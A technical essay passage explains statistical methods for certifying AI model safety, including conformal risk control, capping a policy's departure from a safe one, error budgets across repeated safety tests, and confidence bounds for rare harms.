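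Selective reporting can inflate a score with far fewer attempts. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of responses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish only their preferred version's score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points on the Arena's rating scale. Experiments on the real leaderboard confirmed that submitting several versions helps even when the models are identical. This is a multiple comparisons problem in which readers don't know how many comparisons were made.

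### Leaked test questions

A model can also score too well because its training data contained the test questions. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) cites numerous studies that found evidence of language models having learned benchmark tasks in training. The inflated scores can look like overfitting through reuse, but the remedies differ. Keeping the questions secret prevents leaks, although developers can still overfit to the test through the scores it returns. Noisy scores and pass-or-fail answers limit this overfitting, but they don't help once a model has memorised the answers, because the held-out examples no longer represent new ones. The evaluator then needs new questions, which is why LiveBench, one of the four benchmarks that Allouah and Duchi attacked, regularly replaces its questions.

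## Setting how far a new policy may depart from a safe one

When a trained model fails a safety test, the team can't release it, but they often have an older policy that they know to be safe. If the new model is too risky only because it departs too far from the old policy, the team may be able to limit how far it departs in use without changing its weights.

Many training methods penalise a model for moving away from a reference policy. But developers have to find the penalty's weight by trial and error, and each trial means running a policy that may be unsafe. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Drew Prinster and colleagues argue that records from the safe policy are enough to set how far the new policy may depart from it. Although the effects of a new action are unknown, the developer knows exactly how the two policies' action probabilities differ. The user states a tolerable rate of harm and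 can change it later without retraining.

The method builds on *conformal risk control*, which several of the researchers behind *Learn then Test* published in 2024.

### A dial and a slightly inflated average

Conformal risk control needs a single setting that makes a model's behaviour safer as the user adjusts it in one direction. For example, lowering the threshold of a chatbot's harm filter makes the chatbot safer. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses the confidence level at which a language model stops reasoning and answers as this setting. Such thresholds have no natural scale, so the user chooses an acceptable error rate and the method finds the threshold from data.

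With n calibration prompts and a largest possible cost of B, the procedure is:

1. Record the cost of every calibration prompt at every setting.
2. For each setting, add one imaginary prompt with cost B and take the average: (sum of costs + B) / (n + 1).
3. Start at the most permissive setting and turn the dial towards safety. Stop at the first setting whose inflated average is within the limit.

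The expected cost on the next prompt is then within the limit. This expectation averages over the random draw of the calibration data as well as the next prompt, so the one setting a team ends up with can still have an expected cost above the limit.

With a 5% limit and 3,000 prompts, conformal risk control accepts a setting with up to 149 harmful responses, compared with 82 under Hoeffding's bound. In the earlier example with five filter thresholds, *Learn then Test* rejected the most permissive threshold, which let through 96 harmful responses. Conformal risk control would choose that threshold.

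The proof compares the chosen setting with an ideal one:

1. Suppose we also knew the next prompt's costs. The ideal setting is the first one at which the true average over all n + 1 prompts is within the limit.
2. The next prompt is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, and the ideal setting is the same whichever it is. The expected cost at the ideal setting is therefore that average, which is within the limit.
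3. The real procedure replaces the unknown cost with the largest possible one, so it never stops at a more permissive setting than the ideal one.
4. If each prompt's cost can only fall or stay level as the dial turns towards safety, the cost at the chosen setting is no higher than at the ideal one.

### When a safer setting can cost more

The last step of the proof fails if moving the policy closer to the safe one can raise a cost. Suppose a filter removes the claims in a medical answer that the chatbot is least confident about, and the cost is the share of the remaining claims that are false. If an answer contains one true claim and one false claim, and the chatbot is more confident about the false one, a stricter filter removes the true claim first and raises the cost from 0.5 to 1.

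Prinster and colleagues give a small example in which such costs defeat the procedure. In this version of it, the limit is 2/3 and there are only three prompts:

| Prompt | Setting 1 (most permissive) | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 (safest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

Two of the three prompts, chosen at random, serve as calibration data, and the third arrives next. A setting passes if the costs on the two calibration prompts add up to at most 1.

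If A arrives next, B and C each have a loss of 0.5 at setting 1, so the procedure stops there and A has a loss of 1. If B arrives next, setting 1 fails and setting 2 passes, and B has a loss of 1 at setting 2. If C arrives next, the first two settings fail and the procedure stops at setting 3, where C has a loss of 1. The next prompt therefore always has a loss of 1, although no setting has an average loss above 2/3. This happens because the procedure always picks the setting that handles the missing prompt worst, since leaving that prompt out lowers the setting's average loss.

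Prinster and colleagues change the search to start at the safest setting and stop before the first failure, so it can't jump to a permissive setting that passes by luck after others have failed. This change isn't enough by itself, since the new search makes the same three choices in this example. Their guarantee also depends on stability. If turning the dial by one unit changes any loss by at most K, and swapping one calibration prompt moves the chosen setting by ε on average, the expected loss is at most the limit plus K × ε. In the example, one swap moves the dial by at least one whole setting. With thousands of prompts, one swap usually moves it far less.

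### Capping the ratio of new to old probabilities

Some costs have no dial. A laboratory either can or can't produce a given protein, and no threshold changes that. *Conformal Policy Control* instead adjusts how often the policy takes each action:

capped(a|s) ∝ min( new(a|s), β × old(a|s) ).

Here β is the cap, and the symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a chatbot can give three responses to a prompt:

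| Response | Old policy | New policy | Capped, β = 1 | Capped, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| Helpful | 25% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful | 5% | 50% | 10% | 17% |

For β = 1, the smaller of the two probabilities is 20%, 25% and 5% in the three rows. These add up to 50%, so rescaling doubles them. A β below about 0.29 reproduces the old policy, and a β of 10 or more leaves the new one unchanged.

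To choose β, the method reweights the old policy's records with importance weights and estimates the capped policy's average loss. As in conformal risk control, it adds an imaginary record with the largest possible loss and the largest weight a new record could have. β starts small and increases until just before the estimate exceeds the limit. In this example, with a 10% limit and unlimited data, the method would choose β = 1. The cap also limits the importance weights, so a few records are less likely to dominate the estimate.

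The team then deploys the capped policy by *rejection sampling*. The system draws a response from the new model and keeps it with probability β × old/new, or always if that number is above 1. If it rejects the response, it draws again. With β = 1, it keeps every cautious response, 83% of helpful ones and 10% of harmful ones. It discards half of all draws, so each answer takes two draws on average. For a small β, it is more efficient to draw from the old policy and reject some of its responses. Sampling can be slow either way if the two policies rarely give the same responses. This seems likely for long texts, where the ratio is a product over hundreds of words.

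### What the guarantee requires

For costs between 0 and B, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected cost is at most

limit + max(limit, B − limit) × ε,

where ε is now the average proportional change in β when one record is swapped for another. With a 5% limit, costs from 0 to 1 and an ε of 2%, the bound is 6.9%.

The smoothness condition holds automatically, because changing β by some percentage changes the probability of any action by at most about the same percentage. Stability is still an assumption. For losses that depend on an adjustable parameter, Prinster and colleagues show how to restore the original limit by aiming for a stricter one if K is known. They say a similar correction would work for policies.

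The old policy's true average loss must be within the limit, and its records, together with the imaginary record, must pass the calibration check. Both policies must give some probability to the same actions, which a developer can ensure by mixing a little of the old policy into the new one, and the developer must be able to compute those probabilities. The situations in which the policy acts and the effects of its actions must stay the same as when the old policy generated the records.

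### Three experiments

The first experiment filtered false claims out of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 4,850 medical questions from four collections. Prinster and colleagues tried 20 limits on the share of false claims, from 0.5% to 10%, and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data. Their safest-first search stayed within every limit. It also kept at least as many true claims, and often many more, than *Learn then Test* or a version of conformal risk control that replaced each loss with a steadily falling upper bound.

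This experiment tests the search, not the cap on probabilities. Its losses also jump whenever the threshold passes a claim's confidence score, so K is very large and the theorem's guarantee is weak. The result is good experimental evidence for the search, although GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were false.

The second experiment did use the cap. A model chose which records to learn from in three data sets, on robot arms, aircraft noise and medical spending. Prinster and colleagues invented forbidden choices for the test by marking unusual records as likely to be off limits. The model started with 48 records, made 10 further choices and had to keep the rate of forbidden choices to 20%. The capped policy met this limit while reducing prediction error, and in some cases its error was lower than without the cap.

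In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters designed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial problem that imitates protein design. Without the cap, more than 80% of its designs soon broke the problem's rules. The cap controlled this rate, and limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A 60% failure rate may be acceptable in a search for proteins, but results at that level are weak evidence of how the cap would perform at limits of a few per cent. None of the three experiments applied the cap to a large language model.

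### Regulating a model that someone else trained

A Seldonian algorithm can regulate a third party's model, because its search for a candidate can include ways of restraining a finished model. Prinster and colleagues claim that it can't, but this is true only of the safety test, which can accept or reject the model but not change it.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* came close to this in 2015 by mixing each new policy with the old one before testing it. A team could do the same with another company's model. It could also cap how far the model may depart from the safe policy, choose the cap β on the candidate data, and test the capped policy once on the safety data. The returned policy would then have the usual Seldonian guarantee.

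The cap may well be a better restraint than mixing. In the three-response example, a mixture reaches 10% harm when it uses the new model one time in nine, and it then gives the helpful response only 26% of the time. The capped policy gives the helpful response 50% of the time at the same rate of harm. The cap does better here because the old policy rarely gave the harmful response, and its advantage would be smaller if the old policy had done so often.

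*Conformal Policy Control* adds a way to choose β and justify the choice with the same records, but it gives a weaker kind of guarantee. It also needs more access to the model than a safety test does. An evaluator can test a model by reading its responses, but to cap it, the evaluator must know how probable each response was under both policies. If a company sells access to a model without revealing these probabilities, the evaluator cannot apply the cap exactly.

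### Guarantees over many rounds

When a policy is improved repeatedly, earlier results influence which policy produces the later records, a problem that Daedalus2 left open. The exact weights in *Conformal Policy Control* account for this by summing over every order in which the records could have arrived. That sum has far too many terms to compute, so the experiments used an approximation that the theorem doesn't cover.

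Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, use a different approximation and offer a stronger kind of guarantee. In each round, their method considers a finite set of candidate policies and falls back on a known safe policy if necessary. It estimates each candidate's cost and adds a margin meant to cover the largest underestimate in the set. If the margin is large enough, every candidate whose estimate plus margin stays within the allowed limit is safe, whichever one the method picks.

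The proof gives a failure probability of at most delta if the right margin is known. In practice the method estimates the margin by a bootstrap, so the chance that the chosen policy's cost exceeds the limit in a given round is guaranteed to be at most delta only as the number of rounds tends to infinity. With delta at 5%, this allows one unsafe round in 20 on average. Guo and colleagues report that the method kept to the target and had lower costs than competing methods in an online decision problem, a question-answering benchmark and the filtering of medical claims.

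Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, seek a guarantee that holds at every moment. Their main example is a hospital chatbot that keeps training while in use. An automatic checker looks for errors such as wrong doses, and at most 5% of the released answers may fail the check. The method releases an answer only if the chatbot's confidence is high enough, and it adjusts the required confidence based on the checker's results.

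For each of 15 confidence thresholds, the method keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises when an answer the threshold would release passes the check, and falls when one fails. With a 5% limit and a stake of 0.5, a pass multiplies the score by 1.025 and a failure multiplies it by 0.525. If the threshold is unsafe, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/p is at most p. The method certifies a threshold once its score is high enough, and uses the most permissive certified threshold. With delta at 5% and this fixed stake, certification takes 252 passes in a row, or more answers if some fail. The actual method adjusts the stake as results come in.

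With probability at least 1 − 2 × delta, the share of released answers that fail stays below the limit plus a margin at all times. The margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers released, and includes an allowance for changes in the model. The proof assumes that failures become more common as the threshold becomes more permissive, and that the model changes only between answers and not too fast.

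Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 480 streams of questions from eight benchmarks, 160 streams with deliberately difficult changes in the questions, and 10,300 rounds with models that were still training. It was the only one of ten methods that kept its guarantee and continued to release answers in every setting.

The guarantee is less useful early on, when the hospital most wants protection. If the main constant in the margin were 1, the margin after 1,000 released answers would be about 7 percentage points, more than the 5% limit. The paper also describes a checker that returns its result before the hospital decides whether to release an answer. With such a checker, the hospital could withhold every answer that fails. The method makes more sense when the check takes longer than a user can wait.

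### Limits on harm to individuals and on unsafe training data

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, look at harm to individuals instead of an average. In their example, a treatment helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount, so a rule that maximises the average would treat everyone. Their safe starting policy is to treat nobody, and their method limits the probability that the next person receives the treatment and does worse because of it.

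Nobody can observe this kind of harm directly, since each person in an experiment either gets the treatment or doesn't. But some outcomes rule it out. If outcomes are only good or bad, a treated person with a good outcome was not harmed, and an untreated person with a bad outcome could not have been made worse off by treatment. The method uses such observable proxies for harm to compute a p-value for each new person, and treats only those whose p-value is within the limit.

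For randomised experiments with two possible outcomes, the guarantee holds at any sample size, even if the models used to predict outcomes are wrong. If those models become accurate as the data grow, the method approaches the best average outcome that the limit allows. For data collected without random assignment, the guarantee is only approximate. The limit is a percentage of everyone, including people who are not treated, so under a 5% limit a rule that treats 10% of people could harm half of them. Jin and Egami report that the method controlled harm in simulations, and they applied it to an AI intervention meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

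Another way to stay close to safe behaviour is to train a policy only on safe examples. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) do this for simulated robots, using records that mix safe and unsafe runs. They train a model to score runs, using comparisons of which of two short clips looks safer. They then label 200 randomly chosen runs as safe or unsafe, and use the fixed-sequence version of *Learn then Test* to set the score a run must reach for the policy to imitate it.

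The probability that the procedure certifies a selection with too many unsafe runs is at most delta. In the main experiments, delta was 10% and the limit on unsafe runs was a quarter of the selection. If no threshold passes, the procedure reports this and returns a cautious selection without a certificate.

The certificate covers only the training data, not the policy trained on them. The trained policies stayed within their cost budgets on 12 of 15 tasks, as many as when Haroon and Fleming used a safety label for every run. But the procedure certified its selected data on only four tasks, so most of the safe policies were trained on uncertified data.

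## What the promised error probability counts

Suppose a team's chatbot passes a safety test with delta at 5%. None of the methods in the earlier sections supports the conclusion that the chatbot now has at most a 5% chance of being unsafe, that is, of having a true average cost above the limit.

### Three statements about one procedure

| Statement | In symbols | Who promises it |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm returns an unsafe model with probability at most delta | Pr(returned and unsafe) ≤ delta | Seldonian algorithms, *Learn then Test* |
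| A model that the algorithm has returned is unsafe with probability at most delta | Pr(unsafe, given returned) ≤ delta | None of them |
| The average cost over all repetitions is within the limit | E[cost] ≤ limit | Conformal risk control |

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos et al.) illustrates the first statement. It defines the probability over the random draw of the calibration data and counts a run in which no setting passes as a success. Delta therefore limits the number of runs that return an unsafe setting as a share of all runs, including those that return nothing.

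Delta and the limit are also easy to confuse when both are 5%. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* distinguishes the probability that a model misbehaves from the probability that an algorithm returns a model that misbehaves too often. The limit applies to the first, which is a fixed property of the model, such as a chatbot's harm rate. Delta applies to the second, which comes from chance in which data the team drew.

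An average over repetitions gives little information about any one model. Suppose conformal risk control chose a setting with a 1% harm rate in half of all runs and one with an 8% harm rate in the other half. The average would be 4.5%, which is within a 5% limit, but half the chosen settings would exceed that limit. If the team held the average to 0.25%, it could be 95% sure, by Markov's inequality, of a harm rate within 5%. With 3,000 prompts, conformal risk control would then allow at most 6 harmful responses, compared with 82 under Hoeffding's bound.

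The first statement doesn't imply the third either. Suppose an algorithm returns a model with a cost of 5% in 95% of runs and a model with a cost of 100% in the other 5%. It satisfies the first statement, but its average cost is 9.75%.

### When half the returned models are unsafe

Suppose 90% of a team's candidates are unsafe and each passes the safety test 5% of the time. The other 10% are safe and pass half the time. In 1,000 runs, the team can expect:

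| Candidates | Number | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 900 | 45 |
| Safe | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 |

The algorithm returns an unsafe model in 45 of 1,000 runs, or 4.5%, which is within the promised 5%. But it returns a model in only 95 of those runs, so 47% of the models it returns are unsafe.

The gap between the two percentages depends on how often the algorithm returns anything:

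Pr(unsafe, given returned) ≤ delta / Pr(returned).

If an algorithm returns a model in 95% of runs, at most 5.3% of the returned models can be unsafe. In the example, it returns a model in only 9.5% of runs, so the formula allows up to 53%. Cho and colleagues found that up to 44% of the policies returned after a data split broke a constraint, with delta at 10%. That result is compatible with the guarantee if the algorithm returned a policy in fewer than 23% of runs.

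The example is close to a worst case, because an unsafe model passes 5% of the time only if its true cost is barely above the limit. In the test with Student's t on 3,000 prompts, a chatbot passes with up to 131 harmful responses. A chatbot with a true harm rate of 5.5% passes about three times in 1,000, and one with a rate of 6% passes less than once in 10,000. If all 900 unsafe candidates had a rate of 5.5%, only about 5% of the returned models would be unsafe. With Hoeffding's bound, the share would be even smaller. A user therefore has most reason to worry when the test is precise, safe candidates are rare, and training pushes candidates up to the limit.

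### What a prior would add

The 90% in the example is a *prior probability*, the chance, before testing, that a candidate is unsafe. With this number and the rates at which safe and unsafe candidates pass, anyone can calculate the chance that a returned model is unsafe. With the same pass rates, that chance is 9% if half the candidates are unsafe and 91% if 99% are. The team can't tell from a single test result which of these situations it is in.

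*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* rejects searching only among models that the data give good reason to believe are safe, because such a search runs into the multiple comparisons problem. This objection would not apply to a full Bayesian calculation with a correct prior, which already accounts for all the data that guided the choice of model.

The harder problem is finding the correct prior. The same paper criticises an older approach, chance-constrained programming, for requiring users to know the distribution of the environments a model will face. Requiring a prior over the safety of trained models would demand similar knowledge, and a wrong prior could make the resulting probability badly misleading. The Seldonian promise is weaker, but it holds whatever share of candidates is unsafe. A company that had measured the true harm rates of many earlier candidates could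 estimate that share, although a new training method might make the estimate obsolete.

### Testing again after a failure

A developer whose candidate fails the safety test will usually train another. *The Generic Holdout* showed that the developer can sometimes test the new candidate on the same safety data, although UMass' *Advanced Topics*, a page of the Seldonian tutorial, states that the next run must use entirely new safety data. If the developer learns only whether each candidate passed, and stops at the first pass, then the candidate data and any random numbers used in training determine every candidate the developer would try. The chance of returning an unsafe model within k attempts is then at most k × delta.

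To keep the total error probability within delta, the team has to divide delta among its attempts. The shares can be unequal, as they can for a list of models. For example, the team can allow attempt j an error probability of delta/(j(j+1)). Since 1/(j(j+1)) equals 1/j − 1/(j+1), neighboring terms cancel when the shares are added, so the total never exceeds delta, however many attempts the team makes.

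With 3,000 safety prompts, a 5% limit, delta at 5% and Hoeffding's bound, the schedule gives:

| Attempt | Error probability allowed | Margin (points) | Most harmful responses that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.48 | 75 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 2.82 | 65 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 3.02 | 59 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 3.27 | 52 |
| 10 | 0.05% | 3.58 | 42 |

A team that planned exactly ten attempts and divided delta equally among them could pass any attempt with up to 60 harmful responses. The schedule allows more than that on each of the first two attempts and fewer on later ones, but the team doesn't have to decide in advance how many attempts to make.

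A team still needs a budget even if it draws fresh safety data for each attempt. If every candidate is unsafe and has a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one false pass in 14 attempts is 51%. The advantage of fresh data is that the team can study its failures.

### What a leaked score costs

The list of candidates is no longer fixed if the developers see a score. They might adjust a filter after seeing 90 harmful responses but start again after seeing 400. The next candidate then depends on the safety data, so the union bound has to cover every candidate they might have trained.

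Suppose the team divides delta equally among three attempts. If it learns only whether each candidate passed or failed, a candidate can pass with up to 71 harmful responses on any attempt. If it sees the exact number of harmful responses, the second candidate could be any of nearly 3,000, and it passes only with 15 or fewer harmful responses. The third could be any of almost nine million, which requires a margin of 5.8 points, so even a candidate with no harmful responses fails.

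This correction covers the worst way developers could use a score, so the actual damage may be much smaller. Leaked examples are more dangerous than leaked scores, because developers who read the harmful responses and train the chatbot to avoid them are training on the safety data. The next candidate may then improve on those prompts and hardly anywhere else.

### Continuing after a pass

A company that keeps updating a product has to keep testing after one version passes. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, address this problem for medical software, where new test data are often hard to collect. Most of the team worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was considering how to let companies update approved devices.

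Feng and colleagues' procedure tells the developer only whether it approved each modification. Each sequence of approvals and rejections can lead to a different next test, so ten modifications allow 1,023 possible tests. Dividing delta equally among them would leave about 0.005% for each, and nobody would run most of them. Feng and colleagues instead let the developer assign larger shares to tests in the likely sequences, and pass an approved modification's share on to later tests.

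A share can be reused in this way because the promise concerns the chance of at least one wrong approval. If the approved modification is acceptable, approving it was not an error, so its share is still available. If it isn't acceptable, the run already counts as a failure, and further errors don't change that. In the paper's experiments, these procedures controlled the error rate and approved substantially more good modifications than earlier methods.

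When a candidate narrowly fails, a team may prefer to test it on more prompts. Checking Hoeffding's bound again would use up more of the error budget. *E-values*, measures of evidence like the running scores that Khosravi and Huo use, avoid this. Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, prove that for a fixed list of candidates, suitable sequences of e-values keep the chance of ever passing an unsafe candidate within delta, even if the team checks after every new prompt.

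### Several constraints at once

A chatbot may have to meet limits on harmful answers, false claims and leaks of private data. If it must pass a test for each limit before release, every test can use the full delta. A candidate that breaks the limit on false claims can be released only if it wrongly passes that test, which happens with probability at most delta. The other tests can only make its release less likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same argument when they test several risks together by taking the largest of the risks' p-values.

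This means the Seldonian fairness tests are stricter than necessary in one respect. Thomas and colleagues limited how far a model's average prediction error could differ between men and women, and tested each direction with an error probability of delta/2. But the difference can't exceed the limit in both directions at once, so an unfair model is accepted only if it wrongly passes the test for the one direction where it exceeds the limit. Both tests could therefore use delta.

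The formal Seldonian requirement gives each constraint its own delta, so with ten constraints at 5% each, an algorithm could meet the requirement and still return a model that breaks at least one constraint in up to 50% of runs. A safety test that requires the candidate to pass all ten limits this to 5% of runs. The team would still need to divide delta if it published all ten upper bounds and wanted them all to be correct at once.

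Requiring a candidate to pass every test makes good candidates fail more often. In an example from the FDA's draft guidance on drug trials, an effective drug has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, so it has only a 64% chance of passing both. The FDA generally rejects allowing a higher error probability there to compensate, since this would weaken the evidence on each essential effect.

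If passing any one test is enough, however, delta has to be divided among the tests. A company that tries five definitions of fairness and advertises the one its model satisfies has five chances of a false pass.

### Many teams and unpublished failures

If 100 teams each run one test with delta at 5%, up to five unsafe models will pass on average, even though every team keeps its promise. A regulator who wanted at most a 5% chance of any false pass could set each team's delta to 0.05%. With 3,000 prompts and Hoeffding's bound, the maximum number of harmful responses a model could give and still pass would then fall from 82 to 43.

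If teams share one set of safety data, the limit on the expected number of false passes stays the same, but the false passes can happen together. A sample that happens to contain few difficult prompts could let many similar models pass. Results could also leak between teams. If one team publishes its method after passing and others copy it, their candidates then depend on the shared safety data.

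Publishing only the successes hides the number of failures, which readers need to estimate how many returned models may be unsafe. Suppose the 1,000 runs in the earlier example belong to 1,000 companies, and only those that pass issue a report. The public sees 95 valid reports of a test with a 5% error probability, and 45 of them are for unsafe models. Someone who also knew about the 905 failures could calculate that as many as 53% of the returned models might be unsafe.

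A single company can produce the same effect by testing unsafe candidates on separate data sets until one passes. Its report on that candidate could look exactly as it would if no others had been tested.

### What an outsider would need to see

Before the first test, the developer would have to record the constraints and their limits, the formula for the bound, delta, and the schedule for dividing it among attempts. An outsider would also need to know how the developer drew and separated the safety data. For each attempt, the record would then need:

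- a digital fingerprint of the exact model, including its filters and settings, made before the test;
- the result, whether or not the developer published it;
- everything the developers learned from the test, including scores, examples and informal remarks;
- what the company deployed if the candidate failed.

Medical regulators already ask for some of this. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox* (2025) advises device makers to keep test data sequestered and prevent unauthorised access. In its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, the FDA discourages repeated use of test data, and asks companies that do reuse them to log every access, limit how often they use each case, and disclose unreported results. It also asks for separate results on new and previously used cases, since better performance on the old ones may be a sign of tuning.

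These controls reduce the risk but don't establish a bound of k × delta, because the guidance lets developers see summary performance results. In a strict test, they would see only a pass or fail result.

Outsiders also can't tell from a developer's own log whether it includes every test. An independent evaluator could hold the safety data, run the tests and count the attempts, while the developer tested the model on its own prompts as often as it liked. But a developer that failed could take the same model to another evaluator, so evaluators would have to share their records of failures.

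## Whether the bound itself holds for skewed costs and rare harms

Counting every attempt correctly doesn't help if the bound used in each test fails with probability greater than delta, as bounds based on Student's t and the bootstrap can. The danger is greatest for costs that are nearly always small but very rarely enormous, as is true of many of the harms people most want to prevent.

### Seven bounds on the same data

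Take a test in which 20 of 1,000 responses are harmful, so the sample mean is 2%. With delta at 5%, the usual bounds are:

| Bound | What it assumes about the costs | Margin (points) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Between 0 and a known maximum | 3.87 | 5.87% |
| Empirical Bernstein | Between 0 and a known maximum | 2.06 | 4.06% |
| Betting, with fixed bets | Between 0 and a known maximum | 1.28 | 3.28% |
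| Gaffke | Between 0 and a known maximum | 0.89 | 2.89% |
| Exact binomial | Always 0 or 1 | 0.89 | 2.89% |
| Percentile bootstrap | The sample resembles the population | about 0.8 | about 2.8% |
| Student's t | The sample mean is roughly normal | 0.73 | 2.73% |

All seven also need independent samples. The first five then fail at most 5% of the time, whatever the true distribution, but the last two have no such guarantee.

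Hoeffding's bound is wide because it always assumes the costs have the largest possible variance, 1/4, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains. The variance is that large when half of all responses are harmful, but here it is about 0.02.

*Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) uses the sample variance V instead. Its margin has the same formula as in the truncated bound for off-policy evaluation, with the maximum cost in place of the cap. The last term, 7 ln(2/delta) / (3(n − 1)) for costs from 0 to 1, allows for the chance that V underestimates the true variance. It adds 0.86 points here and would remain even if V were zero.

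The *exact binomial* (Clopper–Pearson) bound is the highest harm rate at which a test would still have a 5% chance of a result at least this good. If the true rate were 2.89%, 5% of tests would produce 20 or fewer harmful responses.

Student's t gives the sample mean plus t × √(V/n), where t is about 1.65 for a sample this large. The *percentile bootstrap* draws 1,000 costs from the sample with replacement, averages them, repeats this thousands of times and returns the 95th percentile of the averages.

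Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, test each possible value m of the true average cost by betting that costs will average less than m. The bettor's money behaves like the running scores that Khosravi and Huo use. For m = 3.28% and a suitable stake, each clean response multiplies the money by 1.013 and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.61, so 1 unit grows to 20 after 980 clean responses and 20 harmful ones. If the true average were 3.28%, this would happen at most 5% of the time, so the method rules out 3.28% and everything above it. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adjust the stakes as results come in, and in their simulations the intervals were much narrower than those from Hoeffding's or empirical Bernstein inequalities.

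Gaffke proposed another bound in 2005, which Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, later rediscovered. For costs from 0 to 1, it works as follows:

1. Add one imaginary observation with a cost of 1 to the n observed costs.
2. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 at n random points. Use the lengths of the n + 1 pieces as weights, and take the weighted average of the costs.
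3. Repeat this about 10,000 times and return the 95th percentile of the averages.

Learned-Miller and Thomas could prove the bound only for 0-or-1 costs and a few similar cases. According to *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026), Vlassis and Thomas have now proved it in general. The same paper shows that in large samples the interval is about as narrow as one based on the normal distribution. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) recommends the interval for ratings and other scores with a few known values, and provides software. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) presents a newer betting interval and calls Gaffke's the previous state of the art in practice.

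These results leave little reason to accept an approximate guarantee when costs have a known maximum. In the earlier safety test with 3,000 prompts and a 5% limit, a chatbot could pass with up to 82 harmful responses under Hoeffding's bound, 130 under the exact binomial bound, and 131 under the approximate bound from Student's t.

### What the gamma simulation tested

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues compared three lower bounds on the mean of a gamma distribution, chosen to resemble importance-weighted returns, with a mean of 100 and a long right tail. They computed 95% bounds from 20 to 2,000 samples and repeated this 100,000 times. Their truncated bound never exceeded the true mean. The Student's t bound exceeded it less than 5% of the time with few samples, and the rate approached 5% as the number of samples grew. The rate for BCa, a bootstrap that corrects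 for bias and skewness, stayed near 5% at every sample size.

The simulation tested lower bounds, but a safety test on costs needs an upper bound, so the result for Student's t is less reassuring than it looks. A lower bound fails when the sample mean is much too high. With a long right tail, this happens when the sample contains several unusually large values, which also raise the sample variance and widen the margin. An upper bound fails when the sample mean is too low because large values are missing. The sample variance is then too small as well, which makes the margin too narrow to make up for the low mean.

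For 95% bounds, a standard approximation puts the error rate of Student's t at

5% ± 11% × skewness / √n,

with a minus for lower bounds and a plus for upper bounds on right-skewed data. The gamma distribution in the simulation has a skewness of 1.4. With 20 samples, the lower bound should therefore fail roughly 1.5% of the time and the upper bound roughly 8.5%. With 2,000 samples, both should be within half a point of 5%. *Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion* (2021) notes that these errors cancel in two-sided tests, so a two-sided interval can have about the right overall error rate even though one of its ends fails too often.

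A skewness of 1.4 is mild. Exponential data have a skewness of 2, and for such data *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) cites a recommendation of at least 4,815 samples for Student's t. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) found that the *bootstrap t*, which resamples the t statistic, needs only about 101 samples to bring its one-sided error rates within 10% of their target. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses has a skewness of about 100. The required sample size grows with the square of the skewness under the approximation above, so Student's t would need about 12 million uses to match its accuracy on exponential data with 4,815 samples.

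The truncated bound can't simply be reversed to apply to costs, because an upper bound on the average of capped costs doesn't account for damage above the cap.

### When a test finds no harm

Suppose a system causes a harm of size 10,000 once in 10,000 uses, at random, and no harm otherwise. Its true average harm is 1 per use. A test of 1,000 uses misses the harm with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. The sample mean and sample variance are then both zero, so the 95% upper bound from Student's t is 0 + 1.65 × 0 = 0. The bound therefore falls below the true average in about 90% of such tests, when it should do so in at most 5%.

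The percentile bootstrap also returns 0, because every resample of zeros consists of zeros. When all the observations are equal, BCa is undefined, and the code Learned-Miller and Thomas used falls back on the percentile bootstrap.

With a maximum cost of 10,000, the guaranteed bounds on the same clean test are 387 for Hoeffding, 86 for empirical Bernstein and 30 for Gaffke. All three are correct, but they are far above the true average of 1.

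More data only partly fixes the problem with Student's t. In a test of 30,000 uses, the expected number of harms is three, but about 20% of the time there is only one or none, and the bound is then too low.

The failure sets in gradually as harms become rarer. Suppose an evaluator applies Student's t to 1,000 responses from a chatbot whose true harm rate is just above the limit:

| Limit on the harm rate | Most harmful responses that pass | Chance of a false pass |
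|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39 | 6% |
| 1% | 5 | 7% |
| 0.5% | 2 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0 | 90% |

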